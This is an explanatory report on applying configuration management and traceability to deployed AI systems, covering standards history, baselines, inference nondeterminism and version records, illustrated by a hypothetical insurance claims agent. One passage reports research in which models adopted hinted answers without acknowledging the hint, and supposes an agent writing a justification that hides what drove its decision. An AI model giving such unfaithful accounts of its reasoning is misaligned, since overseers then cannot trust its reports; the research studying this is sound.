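# Configuration management for AI model weights, prompts, tools and scaffolding

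## Configuration management and the parts of a deployed AI system

Configuration management is the engineering discipline of keeping a product consistent with its documentation and with the changes people have approved. Engineers developed it for missiles and aircraft and later applied it to software. All of these have parts from many suppliers that must fit together and may change long after delivery. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), a handbook for United States weapons programmes that engineers usually cite as MIL-HDBK-61A, defines configuration management as a process for keeping a product's performance, functions and physical make-up consistent with its requirements, design and operating information throughout its life.

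A deployed AI system also has many parts from several suppliers. A company that deploys a language model (a neural network that produces text) connects it to written instructions, ordinary software, outside services and stored data, each of which can change independently. When the system makes a serious mistake, somebody has to find out which versions were in use and who approved them. Traceability is the ability to recover both facts for a given output or action. Whether configuration management can provide it for AI depends on how well methods designed for hardware and conventional software work for parts that are rather different.

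### Origins in the missile programmes

In the late 1950s the US Air Force was hurrying to develop the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles, and roughly half of the Atlas missiles failed. In April 1960 Colonel Ray Soper, a programme officer, put true missile reliability at 56 per cent, while the Air Force was telling Congress it was near 80. According to Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, engineers who studied the test failures found that a number of them came from mismatches between the missile's design and the hardware on the launch pad. In the rush to fix problems, people at the launch site, at the contractors and in the Air Force had modified missiles without recording the changes.

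Undocumented changes were one of several causes of failure. Johnson attributes five of the thirteen failures in the Atlas D test series to random part failures, four to personnel errors, two to the engines and two to design flaws. But an unrecorded change also makes any other failure harder to diagnose, because the engineer's drawings no longer match the missile.

Air Force officers and their engineering contractor, Space Technology Laboratories, responded with configuration control, a reporting procedure that tied each design change to the matching hardware change. They drew on the practice of Boeing, which had joined the programme for a newer missile, Minuteman. Boeing numbered every item it delivered, kept integrated records and ran a change board, on which every affected department reviewed a proposed change and committed the resources to carry it out. The board mattered because a change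 to one part can require changes to others. In Johnson's example, a power engineer moves a subsystem from 5 volts to 7, and every component that uses that power must also change.

The Air Force introduced configuration control on Minuteman in the autumn of 1959 and produced its first general regulations for it in 1962. By then managers had found that if engineers had to attach cost and schedule estimates to each proposed change, the board could control spending as well as design, and lawyers could base contracts on a specific configuration. Colonel Samuel Phillips, who managed Minuteman, promoted this wider version, which became configuration management.

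Minuteman was completed on budget and on schedule, and from the mid-1960s the Atlas, Titan and Thor-Delta rockets exceeded 90 per cent reliability as satellite launchers. Johnson gives configuration management much of the credit. But the Air Force had also improved testing, inspection and training in those years, and Minuteman's solid fuel eliminated the leaks and turbine faults of the earlier missiles. The results are therefore consistent with his account, but they don't show how much configuration management contributed.

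NASA's experience gives a better idea of the work involved. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, Phillips gave the space centres an Apollo Configuration Management Manual in May 1964. It followed Air Force procedures and called for a change board at each centre. Kennedy Space Center had difficulty fitting the scheme to a programme already under way, and did not announce plans to implement it until September 1965. By 1968 NASA officials were worried about a backlog of unapproved interface documents, which define how parts from different builders fit together. Boeing investigated and blamed extraneous material in the documents and complicated processing. The centre overhauled its procedures and cleared the backlog before the first crewed Apollo-Saturn launch that October. A team that adds formal configuration management to an AI system already in service faces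 much the same task.

### The five functions

SAE International's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), the main industry standard, divides the discipline into five functions: planning, identification, change management, status accounting, and verification and audit.

Planning produces a document that sets out who takes part, what authority they have and which procedures they follow. In the next step, identification, engineers select the items they will control separately, decide which documents must describe each one, and give the items and documents unique identifiers. Finally, they release them, which means the right authority has approved them and later changes must go through the formal process.

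Change management takes a proposed change from request to installation. Someone describes and justifies the change, others evaluate its effects on connected items, and a change control board (the group with authority over the approved configuration) accepts or rejects it. Engineers then install the change and confirm that it has reached every affected item and document. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A* defines a deviation as written permission to depart from a requirement for a set number of units or a set period. A deviation leaves the approved documents unchanged, so an operator can meet an urgent need without breaking the rules or rewriting the design.

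Status accounting records which versions are approved, which are installed where, and which changes are pending. It also records the decisions that led from the original requirements to the present configuration, and investigators start with these records after an accident.

Verification and audit test whether the records are accurate. A functional configuration audit formally checks that an item's tested performance meets its specification. A physical configuration audit formally checks that the item as built matches its documentation.

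Each function relies on the ones before it. A board cannot judge a change to an item that nobody has named, and auditors need an approved description to compare the item with. The Department of Defense expects a missing or weak process to lead to wrongly installed parts, maintenance instructions that no longer match the equipment and, at worst, loss of life, though it concedes that such failures can have other causes.

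### Configuration items and baselines

A configuration item is a part of a system that engineers name, version and control separately. It can be a whole guidance computer or a single program running on one. According to the Department of Defense, management begins at the level of the configuration item and covers everything inside it, down to individual screws and software units, even when the item is large. The buyer need not see or control every part, but some organisation in the supply chain must hold the documents for each part and be responsible for changes to it.

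The formal definition of a configuration item has broadened, which makes it easier to apply to AI systems. The 2001 handbook limits configuration items to hardware, software or a combination that "satisfies an end use function". A prompt would fit that wording awkwardly, since a page of instructions does nothing for a user until a model processes it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), international standard 24748-7 for defence programmes, defines a configuration item as an item or group of system elements that people designate for configuration management and treat as one entity. Weights, prompts and stored memory all fit that definition easily.

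A baseline is an approved description of a set of configuration items at a point in time, and engineers define changes relative to it. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A* describes three uses for baselines: capturing a configuration at a moment, committing people to it, and directing management's attention to any departure from it. Each approved change produces a new current baseline, and the old one stays on record.

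Defence practice distinguishes three main baselines by what they describe:

- The functional baseline describes what the whole system must do, and the tests that will show that it does it.
- The allocated baseline describes the share of those requirements that falls to each lower-level item, together with that item's interfaces and tests.
- The product baseline describes the detailed design that goes into production and service, including the tests for accepting each unit.

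Johnson uses the example of a requirement to deliver a one-megaton payload over five thousand miles with an accuracy of one mile. This requirement belongs in a functional baseline. The accuracy that the guidance system needs for the missile to meet it would go in the allocated baseline, and the guidance system's drawings and part numbers would go in the product baseline. If the documents conflict, the functional ones take precedence, then the allocated, then the product. The same requirement can belong to different baselines for different organisations. A requirement that a main contractor passes to a subcontractor is part of the contractor's allocated baseline, but it is the subcontractor's top-level requirement and so part of the subcontractor's functional baseline. Using three baselines is a convention of defence practice, and NASA uses four.

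### Which standards are requirements

For most of the 1990s, a defence contract could require compliance with MIL-STD-973, the military standard for configuration management, just by citing it. According to Gurule and Christensen (2015), in *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, acquisition reform and a 1996 law pushed federal agencies towards standards from industry bodies, and in 2000 the Department of Defense replaced MIL-STD-973 with EIA-649.

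EIA-649 set out principles from which a buyer could build requirements, and revision B stated that it was "not written as a requirements document, per se". As a result, its use in contracts was inconsistent. In 2010 the Air Force argued for bringing back several military standards, and in 2011 a working group reported that no existing standard met the department's needs. An interim military standard, MIL-STD-3046, filled the gap from March 2013. Its successor, EIA-649-1, appeared in November 2014 and turned the principles into "shall" statements for contracts.

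The family has since grown. SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020) is revision A of the defence version, and its *EIA649-2A Configuration Management Acquisition Requirements for Aeronautics and Space* (2024) covers space and aeronautics. CMPIC's *Update on SAE EIA-649 Series of Configuration Management Standards* acknowledges that the shared number has caused confusion, but these two and the parent are separate standards. The parent is still at revision C, SAE International's *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), which the German publisher DIN Media lists as current in 2026.

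The military handbooks have never been binding. The 2001 edition carries a notice that contractors do not have to comply with it, even if a contract cites it as a requirement. The next revision, MIL-HDBK-61B (Department of Defense, 2020), is also for guidance only.

Outside defence, IEEE 828, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2012), set minimum requirements for configuration management of any kind of software or system. IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2023, as it does when a standard goes ten years without revision, but it has authorised a project to write a new one.

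| Document | Latest edition | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-973 | Cancelled in 2000 | Former contract requirement |
| EIA-649 | Revision C, February 2019 | Principles; a buyer can turn them into requirements |
| EIA-649-1 (defence) | Revision A, August 2020 | Requirements, once a contract cites them |
| EIA-649-2 (aeronautics and space) | Revision A, March 2024 | Requirements, once an agreement cites them |
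| MIL-HDBK-61 | Revision B, April 2020 | Guidance only |
| ISO 10007 | Third edition, 2017 | Guidance |
| IEEE 828 | 2012 | Minimum requirements; inactive since March 2023 |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7 (defence) | Second edition, February 2026 | Requirements, which the parties may tailor |

Even the documents in the table that contain requirements take effect mainly through an agreement between a buyer and a supplier. A company that wants its model provider to keep such records would therefore have to negotiate that duty into a contract, although the documents' general principles don't exclude AI. SAE International, for example, applies its principles to products as different as an aeroplane and a machine screw, and explicitly includes software.

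### The parts of a deployed AI system

The core of a deployed AI system is its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set inside the neural network. Some firms add an adapter, a much smaller set of weights that they train on their own material to adjust the model's behaviour. Weights are only data, and an inference stack is needed to run them. The stack consists of the hardware, compilers, numerical code, routing and sampling settings that turn weights and a prompt into text. Sampling settings control how the software picks each fragment of text from the probabilities that the model computes, so identical weights can produce different answers.

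Many companies never hold the weights. They send text to a model provider and specify a model by name. That name may be a snapshot, which the provider fixes to one version, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version.

The remaining parts are outside the model. The system prompt is the standing instructions sent with every request. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. A retrieval store is a collection of documents from which the system fetches relevant passages. Memory holds notes that the system keeps from one task to the next. The scaffolding is the software that builds the model's input, calls the tools, loops over steps and manages the memory. An agent is a system that works through a task with the model choosing the next step.

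In a single step, the scaffolding assembles one input from the system prompt, tool descriptions, any retrieved passages, notes from memory and the current case. The inference stack then runs the model on this input. If the output is a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries out the call, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. A decision may follow many such steps, and engineers may never have reviewed most of the text it was based on.

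Software researchers have begun to describe these parts in configuration management terms. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, runtime images (packaged copies of the software environment), tools, permissions and approval policies among the things an agent's baseline can include. According to the survey, a baseline lets a team attribute a result to a specific configuration and return to a known state when a change fails, the same benefit the missile engineers wanted. Current tools don't fully provide this, according to *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), because they attach their records to separate prompts, traces, evaluations or deployments and offer no common description of the whole system.

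The launch-pad problem also occurs in deployed AI agents. Amazon Web Services, in *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, warns of manual tweaks in one environment, safety settings changed during an incident, and experimental overrides that nobody reverses. Any of these can make an agent behave differently in service than it did in testing.

Other changes begin outside the company. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release of a new model version is not a change event inside the institution that uses the model, so ordinary change control does not catch it. The defence handbooks distinguish the organisation that may alter a document from an "application activity", which may adopt the document for its own use but cannot direct changes to it. A company that rents a model is in the position of an application activity with respect to the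 weights. Unlike a contractor with an approved drawing, it may have no copy of the weights.

### An example: the claims agent

For example, suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle small home-insurance claims. On 14 September 2026 the agent approves a payment of £8,400 for water damage to a kitchen, although the damage came from a slow leak, which the customer's policy excludes. The insurer discovers the error in a review, and on 2 November an investigator asks what was running when the agent approved the payment.

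The agent has five tools, and outside firms operate two of them. It uses no adapter or retrieval store. The model gets the wording of each policy through the policy lookup tool.

| Part | Version on 14 September 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot "Alder-2026-05-12" | Model provider |
| Inference stack | Not visible to the insurer | Model provider |
| System prompt | Version 14 | Insurer's claims team |
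| Scaffolding | Release 3.2 | Insurer's software team |
| Policy lookup, claims history and payment tools | Part of release 3.2 | Insurer's software team |
| Damage estimator, which assesses photographs | No published version | First outside firm |
| Fraud check | Interface version 2; the model behind it has no published version | Second outside firm |
| Memory | No version number; contents change with each claim | The agent, through the scaffolding |

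The three baselines can be applied to a deployed AI system without much difficulty. The insurer's functional baseline would specify that the agent pays valid claims up to £10,000, refuses excluded ones and passes doubtful ones to a person. Its allocated baseline would require the policy lookup tool to return every exclusion in force on the date of the damage, and the damage estimator to distinguish a slow leak from a burst pipe. Its product baseline would list the versions in the table, for the parts that have them.

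By November the system prompt has reached version 17 and the scaffolding release 3.4. In September, version 14 of the prompt may have lacked a clear instruction about exclusions, the damage estimator may have reported the leak as a burst pipe, or a note in memory from an earlier claim may have caused the model's error. The insurer can reinstall prompt 14 and release 3.2 and resubmit the claim, but the test would use November's memory and the outside firm's current estimator. If the agent refused the claim this time, the investigator could not tell whether the memory or the estimator had caused the September error, or whether the model had simply produced a different answer from the same input.

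## What it means for a deployed AI system to be traceable

The investigator of the £8,400 payment wants to know what was running when the agent approved the claim, who had approved that configuration, and why the agent paid for damage that the policy excludes. Traceability covers only the first two questions. Explaining the agent's decision requires other evidence.

*Towards a more efficient use of process and product traceability data* (2018), a paper on industrial production, quotes Olsen and Borit's general definition of traceability as the ability to access any information about a thing, throughout its life cycle, "by means of recorded identifications". Software and security standards emphasise relationships. According to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which people can relate items such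 as requirements, system elements and tests. NIST, the US standards agency, wants people to be able to trace a security-relevant action to whoever it was carried out for.

Some definitions of traceability are wider. The one in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), a study of AI principles and policy documents, includes how a system was created, for what purpose, and why it behaves as it does. By that definition, an insurer with complete version records would still lack traceability until it could explain the agent's decision. The narrower definition makes it possible to judge the records separately from the explanation.

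### Provenance, observability, reproducibility and explanation

Provenance is the history of how something came to exist. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. The provenance of the claims decision would include the customer's photographs, the damage estimator's report and the policy wording. Engineers usually call the provenance of a set of weights its lineage. A provenance record may include approvals but doesn't need them to be complete, since an unapproved prompt also has a history.

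Observability is the ability to understand a running system from outside. According to the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, it depends on traces, metrics and logs that the system's code emits. An observable claims agent would log every tool call it made on 14 September, with times and results. But the log need not include the version of the system prompt or who approved it.

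The European Union's AI Act uses the word "traceability" mainly for this kind of logging. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, to ensure "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. The rule applies from December 2027 to one group of high-risk systems and from August 2028 to another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This list does not include the model's version or who approved it.

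Reproducibility means getting the same result again. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes repeatability, where researchers can reliably repeat their own computation, from reproducibility, where an independent group gets the same result with the original materials. Engineers who run language models generally use "reproducible" for both. They would call the September decision reproducible if the same input to the same configuration gives the same output.

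*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. It defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision, which a plausible explanation may not do.

### What records can answer about the claims agent

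If the insurer logs version identifiers with every payment, it can show that prompt 14 and scaffolding release 3.2 were running on 14 September, and it can use its change records to show who approved them. Few platforms keep all of this automatically. Azarang graded the public documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI systems, and had every grade repeated blind. None of the platforms records by default a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) that covers the model version, instructions, tool definitions and settings together. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 give all or most of this combination a fixed version number, but that number is only a label, so what it refers to can change while the number stays the same.

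Approvals are also harder to trace for AI systems. By default, 13 of the 20 conventional software release platforms record who approved a deployment and when, but only 8 of the 27 AI platforms do. Many of the other AI platforms don't require a separate approval to deploy an agent. The survey covers documented defaults, and a company can add its own records.

Azarang requires that an approval cover what the company actually deployed, come from someone entitled to give it, and fall in the right order relative to the test evidence. A name in the approval field is therefore not enough to establish who approved the configuration. If the claims manager approved prompt 14 based on tests of prompt 13, the mismatch would be visible in good records. Azarang treats justifiability, meaning whether the evidence available at the time justified the release, as a separate question.

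Records also narrow the search for a cause. If prompt 14 contains a clear instruction about exclusions, the investigator can rule out a missing instruction. A saved copy of the damage estimator's report would show whether the estimator mistook the leak for a burst pipe. Even if the estimator made that mistake, its report may not have caused the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports the outcome. For example, a false note in memory can cause an action without providing evidence to support it.

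The investigator has to experiment to find out what influenced the outcome. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model, edits one part of the prompt and runs the model again. In one case, the names of a short function's parameters evidently caused Google's Gemma-3-27B model to misstate the range of numbers the function could return. The model was wrong in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

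The insurer could test the memory note the same way, by running the September input 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. It would need the exact text of the input, including the tool results, and the same model snapshot. If the model wrongly approved the input much less often without the note, that would be good evidence that the note tends to cause wrong approvals, though not proof that it caused this one. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat their system's explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

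Reading the model's written reasoning would take less work, but that reasoning is unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues put a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers have cautioned that tests with hints can overstate the problem. Still, a claims agent could write a tidy justification for the payment without mentioning the note that led to it.

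### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Experiments like these repeat each input many times because a model's answers vary. Much of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and a sampling setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

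*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers. A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

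A model's calculations contain many long sums. The programs that compute them on graphics processors, called kernels, split each sum into pieces, and to save time they split it differently depending on the size of the job. That size varies with demand, because the server groups requests from several users into a batch. One user's sums may therefore run in a different order at a busy moment than at a quiet one, which slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text can then diverge.

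A language model server is deterministic when given exactly the same batch of requests, but a user cannot see or control the other requests in the batch, so the same request can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which the processor's parallel cores finish, which can be unpredictable, plays no part in this variation during normal operation, although many engineers had blamed it. When the lab's researchers repeatedly multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics processor, the result was identical every time. Fixing the seed of the random number generator does not prevent the variation either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the randomness of sampling.

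The researchers measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". This difference is harmless, but the same kind of variation could lead a claims agent to pay a claim on one run and refuse it on another.

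The researchers then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property they call batch invariance. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new kernels were slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

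Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Other researchers looked for methods with less computational overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56 per cent. It suggests this may be why operators mostly confine deterministic inference to debugging and verification. Its method checks only the requests that need determinism and redoes them where necessary. *CoRun* (2026) also argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary, and uses scheduling and padding instead.

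Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore define determinism for the whole system. With the configuration fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state must produce the same tokens, and scores identical to the last bit, at every position both reach. The researchers tested two small models on SGLang and on vLLM, another popular serving program, under four kinds of variation. The table totals their results. FA3 and Triton are alternative sets of kernels for one of the model's main operations.

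| Serving program and mode | Llama3.1-8B: identical pairs out of 784 | Gemma3-4B: identical pairs out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

The deterministic modes worked well for Llama in three of four cases, but all of them failed for Gemma, even when only the batch varied. Mismatched scores do not always change the text, so these figures overstate the differences a user would notice. Vosti, the researchers' own program, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The researchers also formally proved that it is deterministic, given certain assumptions about the hardware and compiler. Vosti is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but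 slower than either program's default.

An operator has to know a system's configuration to reproduce its output, so even perfect determinism would not let the insurer replay the September claim. Qin and colleagues define determinism with the weights, number formats and every relevant detail of the platform held fixed, and the insurer can't see most of these. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version may give a different result.

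A system can be traceable without being reproducible. The 1,000 Feynman texts included 80 variants, but a researcher could trace any of them because they all came from one known configuration. Conversely, if somebody edited a deterministic server's prompt without permission, the server would repeat the same mistake, and nobody could say who had approved the prompt. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) asks which parts of a system need to be deterministic, and at what cost, to meet a given governance requirement. The insurer can trace the £8,400 payment without determinism if it has kept a run record, meaning the exact items, versions and state used in that execution. Determinism would help an investigator find out why the payment was made, because they could edit the input and know that any change in the answer came from the edit.

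### The argument for formal configuration management

The case for applying configuration management to AI systems is that it would make them traceable. It has four premises:

1. People can name and version everything that shapes the system's behaviour.
2. Records show which versions people had approved and which were running at any given time.
3. Nothing changes without authorised approval.
4. Audits can confirm that the system matches its records and its specification.

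If all four are true, an operator can trace any action of the system to an approved configuration.

The premises correspond to existing functions of configuration management. Identification supplies the names and versions, and status accounting supplies the records. NASA lists "historical traceability" among the uses of status accounting data, along with investigations of design problems, and its guidebook on software configuration management gives traceability throughout the life cycle as one of the discipline's purposes. The third premise describes change management and allows a temporary deviation if someone with authority has granted it. The fourth relies on the functional and physical audits.

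In the claims case, the investigator would look up the configuration in force when the payment was made. Each item's entry would lead to the change request that introduced it and to the board's decision. This lookup is reliable only if the records match the running system. If a member of the claims team could edit the prompt without approval, the records might show version 14 while the agent was using a different prompt. The third premise rules out such edits, and the audits in the fourth would provide independent evidence that none had occurred. The lookup covers only the parts identified under the first premise, because a part without a name or version cannot have an entry.

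## Configuration identification for weights, prompts, tools and scaffolding

To satisfy the first premise, engineers have to decide which parts of the system to control separately, then name and version everything that shapes its behaviour.

### Choosing the items

The Department of Defense's handbook gives engineers a checklist of 16 questions, not a fixed rule, for choosing configuration items. If most of the answers are yes, engineers should consider controlling the part separately. The questions include whether a failure would have a significant financial impact, whether the part uses unproven technology, whether it connects to an item that someone else controls, and whether engineers can test it independently. A single yes can be enough if it is important. The claims agent's payment tool is ordinary software, but it should probably be a separate item because it pays out money.

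Each extra item needs its own documents, reviews and tests, and engineers have to define its interfaces with the others. According to the handbook, too many items can make the whole system harder to understand, and fewer are generally better. With too few, each item becomes complex, tests of critical capabilities may come late, and managers can lose track of components installed in different places. If the insurer treated its whole agent as one item, the investigator could not tell from a new version number whether the prompt or the payment code had changed. Treating every sentence of the prompt as an item would soon create more paperwork than the benefit justified.

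NASA's *SWE-081*, guidance on identifying software items, suggests separating parts that change at different rates, come from different suppliers or are reused elsewhere. The insurer's prompt and scaffolding should be separate items because different teams maintain them and the prompt changed more often, with three new versions between September and November to the scaffolding's two. NASA also controls databases, vendor-supplied software, and things that affect the software without being part of it, such as compiler versions and environment settings.

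The defence handbook, however, says that buyers generally should not designate off-the-shelf commercial products as configuration items. Taken literally, that advice would exclude a rented model, which probably influences the agent's decisions more than any other part. The advice makes sense for a component that stays the same after purchase, but a provider can alter a rented model at any time. Several of the checklist questions also support treating the model as a configuration item.

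### Identifiers and digests

According to the Department of Defense, a part number identifies a design, and a serial number identifies one unit built to that design. When marking each unit is impractical, as with rounds of ammunition, a lot number links a group of units to a process, date or event. Software has a name and a version identifier, which developers embed in the source code.

These identifiers have rough equivalents in AI systems. A version of the weights is like a part number, and a running server that has loaded them is like a serial-numbered unit. For an outside service with no published version, the date can work like a lot number. If the supplier of the damage estimator admitted that it was faulty between 10 and 20 September, the insurer could find every claim the fault might have affected.

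A digest is computed from a file's contents, so it identifies the file more reliably than a version number, which people can forget to update or use twice. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same digest under a modern algorithm, so files with matching digests are almost certainly identical. An operator who records a prompt file's digest at approval can later detect any edit to the file.

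A digest does not show who made a file, whether anyone approved it or whether a running server has loaded it. Checking what a server has loaded requires a physical audit. A digest can also change without a meaningful change to the content. For example, saving the same weights in another file format or reordering the fields in a tool description produces a new digest.

Identical files can also behave differently under different software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce on vLLM the tool calling that Moonshot AI's own service gets from Kimi K2, the company's open-weight model. On Moonshot's service, 1,286 of 4,000 test requests ended in tool calls, all correctly formatted. The engineer pinned the model files to one commit, an identifier computed from a repository's contents and history, but tool calling was broken on vLLM 0.11.0. Moonshot now tests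 other companies' hosting of its models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the tests measure how consistently the model calls tools and whether the calls have a valid format.

### What to record for each part

**Weights and adapters.** A model's weights usually fill several files, each of which needs its own digest. So does the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. An adapter needs to be listed with its own digest and that of the weights it modifies, since it is useless without them. Identifiers are particularly important for adapters because small changes to them are hard to notice from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a common way of training adapters. After one training step on a small model, LoRA had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning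 had, and all three detection methods tested had difficulty detecting LoRA changes.

A quantised copy of a model stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied Clef, a Cloudflare model that picks one answer from a fixed list. Quantising the weights to about 4 bits reduced the model's file from 54 GB to 17 GB.

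A quantised copy should be a separate item, and its entry should record the conversion program, the settings and any calibration data (the sample inputs that the program uses to determine how to round). *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that copies of one model made with four conversion programs gave different answers to some of the same inputs. In a test on the image model DeiT, replacing only the calibration sample reversed 46 per cent of the changed answers the researchers examined.

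**Prompts and templates.** The serving software wraps each prompt in a template whose markers separate the instructions from the user's message. According to *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), programs differ in how they apply templates and split text into tokens. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, added an extra start-of-text token even when set to pass the prompt through unchanged. Removing the token raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.34 percentage points. An operator who controls the serving software should therefore save the exact tokens the model received, along with the prompt and template versions.

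Ollama applied a penalty for repeated words by default. When Pape and colleagues switched it off, the GSM8K score of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B rose by 11.67 points. If a configuration file leaves a sampling setting blank, the value depends on the default in the installed version of the software. The list should therefore give a value for every setting.

The **reasoning effort** setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium to reduce delays. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

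Two other changes made matters worse. An update on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning from an idle session once, but it cleared it on every turn, which made the agent forgetful. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with this line, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop. None of the three changes affected the API or the inference layer. A configuration list that recorded only the model's name would have missed them all.

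A tool schema is the description the scaffolding gives the model of a tool's name, purpose and inputs. Changing its wording can affect when the model calls the tool, so the schema needs a version and a digest, as the prompt does. The code or outside service that carries out the call needs a separate identifier.

A retrieval index is a searchable structure built from a document collection. Its configuration entry should identify the documents, the model that converts passages into numbers for comparison, and the settings used to split documents into passages. Changing any of these can change which passages the agent retrieves for the same question.

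**The inference stack.** Pape and colleagues ran five models on five serving programs and a reference implementation, using the same weights, hardware and prompts and setting the temperature to zero. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K, which scored 78.47 per cent on the reference implementation and 61.87 per cent on Ollama. An extra token and a repetition penalty explained much of this gap. Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected these defaults, and no single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

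The researchers recommend that people who host a model report the serving program and its version, the exact model file, the number format, the hardware, the template handling and the relevant optimisations. They recommend that people who rent a model report the provider, the exact model name, the date, all the settings they sent and any system fingerprint, a label that some providers return to identify their current setup.

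Even a host can miss part of the stack. For one operation in Clef, the widely used transformers library selects one of three kernels based on which software packages it can load. The version that Blagojevich and Sunderland used did not report which kernel it selected. Switching between two of these kernels changed 14 of Clef's 2,400 test decisions, so the list should include the kernel that ran.

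### Identity of bytes and identity of behaviour

Two systems can have identical weights and behave differently, or have different weights and behave almost the same. The table gives an example of each combination. Clef-flash is a smaller version of Clef, and llama.cpp is another program for running models. The compiler fault comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers its service in 2025.

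| | Same or nearly the same behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Clef after a restart of llama.cpp: all 2,400 outputs identical | Claude Haiku 3.5 after a compiler fault: the most probable token sometimes dropped |
| Different weights | Clef-flash at 8 bits: 183 of 31,275 answers changed, one fewer correct | Clef-flash at 4 bits (NVFP4 format): 1,426 answers changed, 297 fewer correct |

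Whether behaviour counts as nearly the same depends on the measure. Out of 31,275 answers, another 4-bit copy, this one of the larger Clef, got only six fewer right than the original. But Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 1,000 of its answers differed from the original's. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

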